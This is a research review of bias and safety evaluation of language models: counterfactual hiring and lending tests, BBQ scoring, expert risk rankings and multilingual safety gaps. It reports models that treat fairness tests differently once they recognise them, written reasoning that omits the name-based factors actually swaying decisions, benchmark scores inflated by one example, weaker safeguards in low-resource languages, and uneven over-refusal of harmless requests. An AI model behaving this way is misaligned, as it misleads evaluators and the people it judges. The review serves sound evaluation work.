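But dividing the work between safety and fairness research protects people only if both can affect decisions. Cancer patients have oncologists with their own hospitals and budgets. In AI, research labelled as safety feeds into documents that can delay a model's release, while fairness research usually does not. This difference is a stronger argument for including group harm in safety than any claim about researchers' motives, and it concerns what companies must do more than what the field is called. Silva and Oduro warn that a simple merger could absorb research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". Those terms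 favour automated scores, while research on harm to Black communities relies much more often on interviews, audits and studies of systems in use.

### The case for a narrow word

Several people made the opposite case to the journalist Reed Albergotti in March 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, said that preventing this and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, advised people to name the specific problem they mean, such as deepfakes. Albergotti (2024) agreed in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, and compared the wider use of the term to making the US workplace safety agency also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

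The point about precision is sound. A test for help with biological weapons doesn't measure fair lending, and the two need different experts. But the workplace comparison also supports a broader definition of safety. The United States' workplace safety agency can leave discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, while most company frameworks have no such counterpart. Separate names do no harm when someone is responsible for each problem, but a narrow definition of safety may leave nobody responsible for discrimination.

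Albergotti also made the political argument that tying bioweapons to disputes over diversity would expose both to partisan attack. Later events partly support him, because the order that President Trump revoked in 2025 had covered both AI safety and discrimination. Britain's institute, however, dropped only its work on bias, so its broad remit did not end its other work. Work on bias lost official support in both countries, and it is not obvious that a separate name would have prevented this.

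Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, disputed the history, telling Albergotti that safety work at universities and technology companies had always been broad and that the British institute had narrowed it. Her examples were young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, all of which she said had some support in both US parties. Two of the three are harms to particular age groups, so some kinds of group harm are less divisive than others.

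### What safety engineers can assess

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), by a group largely from the University of York, proposes a middle position. It starts from system safety, the discipline used to make aircraft and nuclear plants safe. Engineers in this field judge a risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, then reduce it to an acceptable level. Traditionally they have counted only physical harm to people, property and the environment. The York group would add psychological harm, as Britain's Online Safety Act does, but not "systemic" harm, a category in which it includes racial bias in health care and the erosion of democracy.

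Their first reason is that systemic harms are often indirect and slow, and depend on politics and culture, so engineers can't identify or estimate them with existing methods. Their second is that including these harms would widen the meaning of safety to cover nearly everything people value. The philosopher John Tasioulas made the same complaint about the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit, which he said brought in "pretty much all values under the sun".

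The first reason is convincing for the erosion of democracy, which no test of a single model could measure. It is much weaker for unequal error rates. To show how engineers could assess psychological harm, Fearnley and colleagues use a "bow-tie" diagram, which they apply to abusive answers from a chatbot. The same steps work for a false match in the police face-search system:

1. Put the unwanted event in the centre: the software lists an innocent person.
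2. List the causes on the left, such as a similarity threshold that is too low.
3. Between the causes and the event, add controls that could prevent it, such as a higher threshold.
4. List the consequences on the right, such as questioning or arrest.
5. Between the event and the consequences, add controls that limit the damage, such as a check by a trained operator.

An engineer can then estimate the likelihood separately for each group, as the National Physical Laboratory did. The remaining difficulty is deciding what rate is acceptable, but engineers face the same question with physical harm.

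Psychological harm is also a poor substitute for the harms the proposal leaves out. Fearnley and colleagues define it broadly enough to include frustration and alienation, and suggest that people whom AI systems have wrongly accused of debt or caused to be arrested probably suffered it. Their approach would therefore count a rejected applicant's distress but not the lost job, and it might count no harm if the applicant never learned that biased software was responsible.

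The second reason is stronger. "Systemic harm" is so broad that a safety team responsible for all of it could hardly set priorities. A narrower addition, such as a limit on the rate of specified harms in each group, would mostly avoid this problem.

### Whether extinction comes first

Others accept that discrimination is serious but rank it far below human extinction. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other issues would no longer matter once everyone was dead. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said the same year that the prospect of machines much smarter than people was a more serious threat than bias.

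This view is based on the expected number of deaths. Participants in one forecasting tournament put the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. With 8 billion people alive, that means 240 million expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. The argument also includes minorities, who would die with everyone else and could never be compensated.

Critics answer that concern about unlikely future disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. The publication counts give this only limited support. Ethics kept its share of papers across the ten conferences while safety's share grew thirteenfold, but ethics' share fell at the machine learning and language conferences, to 4.2% in 2025. The counts don't measure funding or political attention, where competition may be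 fiercer.

A better reply is that the size of a problem isn't enough to decide how to divide effort. If thousands of people already work on one danger and a handful on another, the next researcher may achieve more on the smaller danger. A developer can also work on both, since asking a model to rank job applicants under different names takes little time from the developer's biological weapons specialists. The extinction argument is a good reason to give catastrophic risks more resources and stricter triggers, but it doesn't justify having no trigger for discrimination.

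### How specialists compare the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to compare 24 risks directly. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

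The experts estimated that, without new precautions, dangerous AI capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and weapons and cyberattacks had a 21.0% chance. The concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits followed at 18.0%, with overlapping margins of error. The experts estimated that five risks would still have a chance above 10% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. These included inequality and unemployment, at 11%, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 12%. These experts thought unequal economic effects could themselves be catastrophic, so they did not see a choice between preventing catastrophe and pursuing fairness.

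Neither discrimination nor unequal performance across groups was among those five, or among the five risks with the highest average severity. Yet the specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for every risk on the list, including these two, even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, so the order of the risks is more useful than the percentages.

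The severity scale may have lowered discrimination's position. It classes "clear to systemic discrimination" as minor, alongside non-fatal injuries, and reserves the top level for "systemic oppression at global scale". An expert who judged the same harm by its financial cost could rate it much higher. One panellist estimated that biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending cost more than $2 billion a year, which the scale classes as severe.

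Another panellist asked what biased systems should be compared with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain patients seem healthier than they are, so those patients miss out on transplants and more of them die waiting. If the alternative is a blood test that their insurance does not cover, it is unclear how many of those deaths should be attributed to the formula.

The ranking also depends on who was asked. The panel was 68% male, and of the 211 members whose region is recorded, 167 were from North America or Europe and 2 from Africa. The panel may therefore have underrated harms that are more familiar in other regions.

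The panel largely agreed that governments and developers of general-purpose models were highly or primarily responsible for addressing most risks. It judged users and people affected by others' AI decisions to be the most vulnerable, but gave them little responsibility. One expert pointed out that a biased lending system puts the bank that uses it at risk, but puts a refused applicant, who never used the system, at far greater risk.

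## Experiments that change only who the person is

Researchers can use a counterfactual test to check directly whether a lending or hiring model treats groups differently. They change only a person's apparent identity and see whether the output changes. For example, they submit the same loan application once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Any consistent difference between the answers comes from the name, because nothing else changed.

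Social scientists first used the method on people. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names common among white Americans, such as Emily or Greg, received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, another team reported a gap of 1.6 points after sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

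*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests on hiring, lending and medical triage that costs under $10 per model to run. Testers can state a person's age or sex outright, or change the dialect the person writes in.

### One test from prompt to statistic

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the job-application experiments to 14 language models. They worked in four steps:

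1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each advertisement they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name.
3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The model saw one candidate at a time, and the researchers turned off the randomness in its answers.
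4. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

This produced 24,024 pairs for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes only to the white candidate in 953 pairs and only to the Black candidate in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different answers. If b and c are the two counts, the statistic is

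χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

If names made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a value of 186. But the test treats all pairs as independent, even though each advertisement is used in four pairs. So Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

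GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men and white candidates, and was the only model to significantly favour either group. The newer models either showed no clear gap or leaned the other way.

| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
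| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to train prejudice out of their models first overshot and then improved. They did not test this explanation, and the 2023 end of the trend is based on a single model. They also point out that a bias in favour of Black candidates is no fairer than the reverse. Such a bias is still a distributional harm, in this case to white candidates.

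The gap is a net figure, so a model could have no gap and still decide thousands of applications based on the applicant's name. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names.

### Multiple-choice tests of bias

Developers usually report a different kind of test. Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, say that nearly every major model report includes results from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. *BBQ* (2021) contains 58,492 questions about nine traits, including age, gender, race, nationality and socioeconomic status.

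Each question follows a short story about two people from different groups. The model can choose either person or answer "unknown". Some stories leave out the fact needed to answer, so "unknown" is correct. Others supply the fact, so the correct answer is one of the two people. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) gives a scoring example in which "the girl" counts as a biased answer if the question is who is bad at maths, and "the boy" does if the question is who is good at maths.

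The bias score is

s = 2 × (biased answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

It runs from −1 to 1. A score of 1 means that every choice of a person fits the stereotype, and 0 means that the choices lean neither way. For ambiguous stories, testers multiply the score by the model's error rate:

s(ambiguous) = (1 − accuracy) × s

Multiplying by the error rate makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose one model correctly answers "unknown" to 990 of 1,000 ambiguous questions and picks the stereotyped person in the other 10. Its score is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. A second model gets 300 wrong, picking the stereotyped person in 155 of them, so its score is 0.3 × 0.033, also 0.01. The two models look equally unbiased, although the first picks the stereotyped person every time it picks anybody.

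Models can also learn to pass BBQ from a single example. Deng and colleagues tested a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 that its developer had not yet trained to answer users, and it got 79.9% of BBQ questions right. When they put one solved BBQ question in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 99.0%, higher than the 96.1% of the developer's finished version. Training the model on one question instead raised its accuracy to 92.9%. The model had learned to answer that there isn't enough information whenever the story doesn't say who did it.

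Their results for some other models are weaker evidence. Mistral 7B's score rose from 0% to 97.8%, but random guessing would get about 33%, so the model had probably been failing to answer in the required format at first. The Qwen result is stronger because that model could already do the task.

The rule that passes BBQ is of little use in most real decisions. An employer choosing ten of 200 applicants to interview needs ten names, so a model can't answer "unknown". Scores also depend on how the tester words the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's age bias score on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.11 to 0.32 across 22 prompt variations. A developer who tried several prompts could therefore publish the most favorable score.

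### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The best-known experiments on decisions tested models that are now old, but later researchers have reused their designs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues wanted to find discrimination before anyone used a model for a given purpose. They had a language model describe 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, a visa or an organ transplant, in which "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They then filled in every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts.

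Instead of counting answers, the researchers recorded the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 gave to "yes". They compared each group with a 60-year-old white man. In its simplest form, their discrimination score is

score = log[p ÷ (1 − p)] − log[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

where p is the probability of "yes" for the group and p₀ is the probability for the 60-year-old white man. If p₀ is 50%, a score of 1 means the group's probability is 73%. If p₀ is 90%, the same score means only 96%. The logarithms stop decisions that are nearly always "yes" from hiding a preference, but they also mean that equal scores can affect very different numbers of people.

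Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial preferences shrank when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race. Tamkin and colleagues greatly reduced the differences by adding instructions to the prompt, such as a statement that discrimination is illegal.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found bias in the opposite direction. They tested embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. These models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and female-associated names in 11.1%. In some sets of comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage every time. Adding a sentence about the law to a prompt can't fix this, because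 embedding models don't answer questions. Résumé length and how often a name appears in ordinary text also affected the rankings, so part of the effect may come from rare names.

Changing a writer's dialect can reveal prejudice that changing their name does not. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models texts in African American English and in standard American English, then asked about the writer without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

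When the researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the adjectives it favoured were all positive, but they were all negative when it was given only text in African American English. Across the models, speakers of the dialect were assigned less prestigious jobs. In an invented murder trial, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against nonstandard writing doesn't explain it. Training on human feedback had improved the models' explicit statements about Black people but left the hidden stereotypes in place.

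All these experiments concern people whom a model judges. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, instead examines fairness towards the person using the chatbot. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers generated answers to real opening messages, changing only the user's name. A language model then judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Because answers also vary at random, the researchers subtracted the cases in which the difference went against the stereotype.

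The net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs across random English prompts. It was higher for some tasks, exceeding 2% when users asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a story. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of answers by gender or race. The model's judgements matched those of human raters well on gender but less well on race, so the low rates for racial stereotypes are less certain. Changing only the names also can't show whether ChatGPT serves people worse because of how they write or what they ask about.

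### Realistic hiring prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that short instructions not to discriminate, which had seemed to remove most bias from hiring decisions, did so only in unrealistically simple prompts. They used real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names, and included one of four instructions against bias. In simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

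They then added details that an employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, and sometimes an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates and women. Adding the culture description from Meta's website widened the gap for Mistral's model from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

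The gaps were hard to predict. The gaps disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked the three larger models to reason before deciding, but came back when the researchers also asked for only the top 10%. Removing Meta's language about diversity, which the researchers had suspected was responsible, made little difference.

The models' explanations did not expose the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the apparent race or gender changed, but race and gender never appeared in its written reasoning. This is a problem for laws such as Colorado's new one, which rely heavily on explaining decisions to the people affected, because a rejected applicant would get a plausible reason with no mention of the name.

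These prompts were still simpler than real hiring, and they usually lacked a detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, and they did not test age.

### Fair choices that are easier to overturn

A model that chooses the same candidate regardless of race may still give up that choice more easily for some groups. *FairStress*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in October 2026, tests for this. Its 300 scenarios span 29 areas and involve choices such as which of two engineers to hire or which of two patients should get the last dose of a scarce medicine. In some scenarios one person is clearly the stronger choice, and in others neither is.

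The test has three stages. The model first chooses between two candidates. The tester then swaps their apparent identities and checks whether the choice stays the same. Finally, the tester adds a persuasive statement, for example that a senior leader has privately recommended Candidate B, and checks whether the model changes its choice. Each statement has a matching version in favour of the other candidate. These variations, combined with different ways of signalling identity, from no signal to an explicit label, produce more than 13 million test cases.

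Suppose a model always picks the stronger of two candidates at first. After a manager comments in favour of the weaker one, it rejects the stronger candidate 10% of the time if that person is white and 20% of the time if that person is Black. An ordinary counterfactual test would miss this disparity because it changes the candidate's race without adding the manager's comment.

Ai2 found that the same argument made models, including Claude, GPT, Llama and its own Olmo, more or less likely to change their decisions depending on which group it favoured. The models were nearly even-handed when prompts gave no hint of identity, and less so as the hints became more explicit. They also explained their decisions differently when the prompt contained demographic information.

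*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks such differences down into measurable parts, including an explanation's length, tone, hedging and vocabulary complexity. A shorter or vaguer explanation matters to someone who wants to appeal, even if the decision was right.

### Users who seem young, old or less educated

Few of these experiments provide much evidence about age, and even fewer about schooling. Tamkin and colleagues removed any scenario that mentioned children or students, partly to avoid phrases such as "a 90-year-old child". OpenAI's study varied only first names. Morla and colleagues left age out because a name can't signal it reliably, and stating it in the text would be a different kind of experiment.

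Tamkin and colleagues provide some evidence about older users. In one check, they rewrote the scenarios in the first person, so that the applicant asked about their own case. The overall pattern held, with older people faring worse. They ran this check on Claude 2.0, and newer models may behave differently.

To test the effect of a user's education, researchers can add a short description of the user to a question with a known answer. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that models tended to answer less accurately, or refuse more often, when the description indicated little education. This is a quality-of-service harm that users are unlikely to notice, because they don't already know the right answer.

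OpenAI tests whether a model follows the company's rules for minors in conversations with under-18s, but these tests don't compare the model's answers when a child and an adult ask the same question. OpenAI has published how ChatGPT stores the facts that users give about themselves, so outside researchers could run that comparison with any profile, such as a 12-year-old or a retired farm worker who left school at 14.

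The results would be harder to interpret than those of résumé experiments. A good answer to a child uses simpler words, and sometimes a model should decline to tell a child something it would tell an adult. Testers would therefore need to decide beforehand which differences are acceptable. They might accept a simpler explanation of how vaccines work, for example, but not a less accurate one. Differences in factual accuracy are the easiest to judge, since users of every age and education need correct facts.

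Real users also rarely state their age or schooling. Models can infer such things from how people write, so experiments could vary spelling and grammar instead of adding a description of the person. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their scenarios with typos and missing words to see whether the gaps between groups changed, but they did not compare careless writers with careful ones.

### What a name conveys

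Names are a poor stand-in for identity. Morla and colleagues found that the names they used conveyed race almost perfectly but also suggested social class. An experiment with names therefore can't separate a penalty for being Black from a penalty for seeming poor. The combined effect is what matters to an applicant, but a regulator may need to tell the two apart because many laws prohibit discrimination by race but not by income.

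Having a name on a résumé can also affect its rating, whatever race or sex the name suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to otherwise identical résumés without them. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether that name was Black, Hispanic or white. A test that only compared the groups with one another could have missed this.

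Removing names from résumés doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard or Morehouse, or one whose students are mostly white, Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but race was probably at least part of the reason, because the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signals for race.

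Few experiments vary income itself. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) comes close, using 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. It varied both the applicant's name and the reason for the hardship, such as losing a job after weak sales or after missing shifts because of drinking. Across 14 models, the reason mattered between several and about ten times as much as race or gender. The models gave less to people whose own choices had caused their problems, as people in Western countries tend to do. Whether a model should copy that judgement is a moral question, but a welfare office that used one would apply it to every claimant.

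### When equal treatment is wrong

A counterfactual test assumes that a person's identity should not change the answer, but sometimes it should. A doctor needs to know a patient's age and sex before recommending cancer screening. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Fairness Problem* (2025) warns that models are poor at recognising when such distinctions matter, which can make their answers inaccurate or misleading.

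Some researchers now test for both kinds of mistake. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses a benchmark in which some questions call for treating two groups differently and others call for treating them the same. A score of 1 means the model always distinguishes the two kinds of question, and 0 means it can't. A model that ignores identity altogether would pass a counterfactual test but fail this one.

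The objection is weaker in hiring. If two résumés differ only in the name, an employer has no obvious reason to prefer one. Some people would make an exception to correct past discrimination, and Ai2 acknowledges that its test does not cover that view of fairness. But a model that favours some applicants by 12 points under one prompt and not at all under another is not following an affirmative action policy. The objection is much stronger in medicine, where testers need to know the right treatment for each patient before they can call a difference unfair.

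### How much depends on the test

Earlier studies disagreed about which groups models treat worse, sometimes even when they tested the same model. Lukk suggests that the format of the question explains much of this disagreement. Models slightly favoured minority applicants when he asked them to rate appeals for help one at a time, but slightly penalised some minority groups when he asked them to rank several appeals.

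The results also depended on how obvious the test was. Lukk gave models $10,000 to divide among several applicants. When the applicants' appeals differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the appeals also described different circumstances, the gap was $121. Models may discriminate less when they detect a fairness test.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to reproduce the reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After 40,726 requests, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a clear gap between white applicants and another group. They corrected for the number of comparisons, since 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings 0.05 points higher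 than white applicants on a five-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant after the correction.

The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking at least as much as race did. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places. A larger hiring test ruled out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black applicants, but the lending and triage tests were not precise enough to rule out a small penalty.

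Vohra and Ravikiran also offer a simpler explanation for the equal treatment in obvious tests, which is that a tie may just be the sensible answer when applications are otherwise identical. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time, and they did the same when only a hobby differed. These ties don't prove that a model is hiding a preference, but they do make this kind of test nearly useless. When asked what the obvious tests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for tests with more varied applications.

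This absence of gaps is consistent with Karvonen and Marks, who found large gaps only when the prompt included details about a company. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts. No one has shown that the newest models would stay fair if an employer added its own culture statement and asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

Chance differences can also look like bias, as in the simulations by Lum and colleagues. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues interpreted the spread of scores across six groups as substantial discrimination. They then proved that chance alone would produce nearly all of that spread. In their corrected analysis, they found only small effects in hiring, with white men scoring lowest.

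The hiring software employers use can differ from everything tested in these experiments, because it may combine a language model with older ranking methods, personality tests and the employer's own rules. *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (Sunil, June 2026) reported that AI hiring tools may disproportionately reject Black and Asian applicants, the opposite of what most recent experiments on chatbots would predict.

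## Safety tests across languages and countries

Nearly all the experiments on hiring and lending were in English, as is most safety research. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. English-only papers outnumbered papers on other languages by 5 at the start of that period and by 83 at the end. A model that reliably refuses English requests for help with a crime may have had little testing in Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers.

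### Why a model can be less safe in some languages

A model learns languages in the first stage of training, from huge amounts of text. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if little digital text exists in it, however many people speak it, and they usually count Bengali as one. A model that is weak in a language may misinterpret a dangerous request or answer a sensible medical question with bad advice.

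Safety training comes later, when developers teach the model which requests to refuse and how to answer sensitive ones. They do this mostly with English data, according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026). A model can therefore learn enough Swahili to answer a harmful request without learning to refuse it in that language. Many companies also use filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, but these are often built around English too. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which such filters became much less accurate when testers fully adapted the prompts to African languages.

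Gaps in testing let these weaknesses persist. Mustafa and Wu examined 27 sets of safety tests and found that only 7 focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 tests of general ability they reviewed.

Another cause is how models split text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that they read and write. Developers usually build the tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, from largely English text, so it keeps common English words whole and breaks many words in other languages into several pieces.

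Suppose a 1,000-word health leaflet takes 1,300 tokens in English and three times as many, 3,900, in translation. The extra tokens have three effects:

- **Price.** At $5 per million tokens, processing the leaflet costs 0.65 cents in English and 1.95 cents in translation.
- **Memory.** A model that can hold 130,000 tokens at once has room for 100 English leaflets but only 33 translated ones.
- **Length of answers.** If a clinic limits its chatbot's answers to 1,300 tokens, the chatbot can give the whole leaflet in English. In translation it has to stop after a third, perhaps before the warning about side effects.

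The ratio of three is an illustration. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers can reduce this gap by building the tokeniser from more varied text. People with a flat-rate subscription don't pay by the token, but a school or clinic that builds its own chatbot usually does.

### The public institutes' joint test

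*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of public AI safety institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in different languages. The participating institutes and government offices came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They took about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model, and translated all or some of them into nine languages. Speakers of each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

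On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not specify which model got which score. Scores in other languages tended to be slightly lower than in English, but within about 10–15%. Mandarin and Japanese also scored lower, so the gap was not limited to languages with little digital text. Protection against trickery was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about 50% of answers in this category were acceptable for at least one of the models.

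Models did not always perform best in English. On privacy, the acceptability of English answers was about 8 points below that of answers in the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. The Canadian team found that when a model gave an acceptable answer in only one of Cantonese and English, that language was as likely to be Cantonese as English.

Some low scores reflect poor command of the language more than weak safeguards. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was a certain girl's parent, one model switched to English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. An answer like this is useless but doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

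The institutes also had a language model judge every answer and compared its verdicts with the human annotators'. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. The most common reason was that a model opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. These disagreement rates are as large as the differences between languages that the institutes were trying to measure, so a developer who relies on an automated judge could miss a real difference or report a false one.

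The human verdicts have weaknesses too. Most languages had only a few annotators, and the results come from a single run. The exercise dates from February 2025, and both models are now old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises by the network, the last in July 2025, and found no later one.

### Whether the gap is closing

Newer models do much better on general knowledge tests in languages with little digital text. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's score in a language as a percentage of its English score. The table compares these percentages with those in a version from several models earlier.

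| Language | Opus 4.1 | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.8% | 99.2% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 96.3% | 52.7% | 87.0% |

Anthropic changed the test and the settings between the two versions, so the size of the improvement is approximate. Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, reaches 98.5% in Yoruba. The remaining gap is largest in Haiku, the small model, which matters if a school or clinic can't afford a better one.

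There is less evidence on models' safety across languages than on their knowledge. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures, broken down by language, for how often its models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of them in English, 1.06% in Hindi and 1.09% in Arabic. For its predecessor, Opus 4.5, the rates were 0.22%, 1.49% and 1.35%. The gap between Hindi and English fell from 1.27 percentage points to 0.69, partly because the newer model refused more in English. On harmful requests, scores were similar across languages, though slightly worse in English.

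These differences are small, but the test had become too easy to reveal much. Anthropic therefore generated 140,000 harder prompts and ran them only in English.

Anthropic's more recent report on harmful requests, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, gives less information about individual languages. It states that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when tested without the instructions and extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its own products. That figure combines Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. If each language had an equal share of the prompts, the model could have scored 97% in six of them and about 81% in the seventh. Yong and colleagues recommend that developers report the score for the language with the lowest score, which is the worst-group rate applied to languages.

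Small open models still show a clear safety gap between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B received the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. It gave no unsafe answers in English. Across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%), with rates ranging from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

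The evidence is stronger for Swahili than for Tagalog. Tagalog had 5 unsafe answers where English had none. If language made no difference, all 5 failures would occur in the same language about once in 16 times. For the 8 failures in Swahili, the figure is about once in 128. The prompts were also machine-translated, and a small model judged the answers. The institutes' results show how unreliable automated judges can be outside English.

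Refusals and unsafe answers don't capture everything that users lose. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much less useful a model's answers become because of safety training. They compared four large open models with versions that lacked the training, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. A language model chose the more helpful answer in each pair. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of pairs in which it preferred the version without safety training, and the extra cost relative to English is

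extra cost = cost in the language − cost in English

For example, if the judge preferred that version in 40% of English pairs and 55% of Korean pairs, Korean speakers would be worse off by 15 percentage points.

Across 1,800 prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, safety training worsened answers to harmless questions more in most of the other languages than in English. In many of those languages it also gave less protection, so speakers got more harmful answers to dangerous questions. Chinese gained about as much protection as English, but its answers to harmless questions still worsened more in most models. In one model, Qwen3, these answers worsened little in some languages only because its safeguards often failed to engage there.

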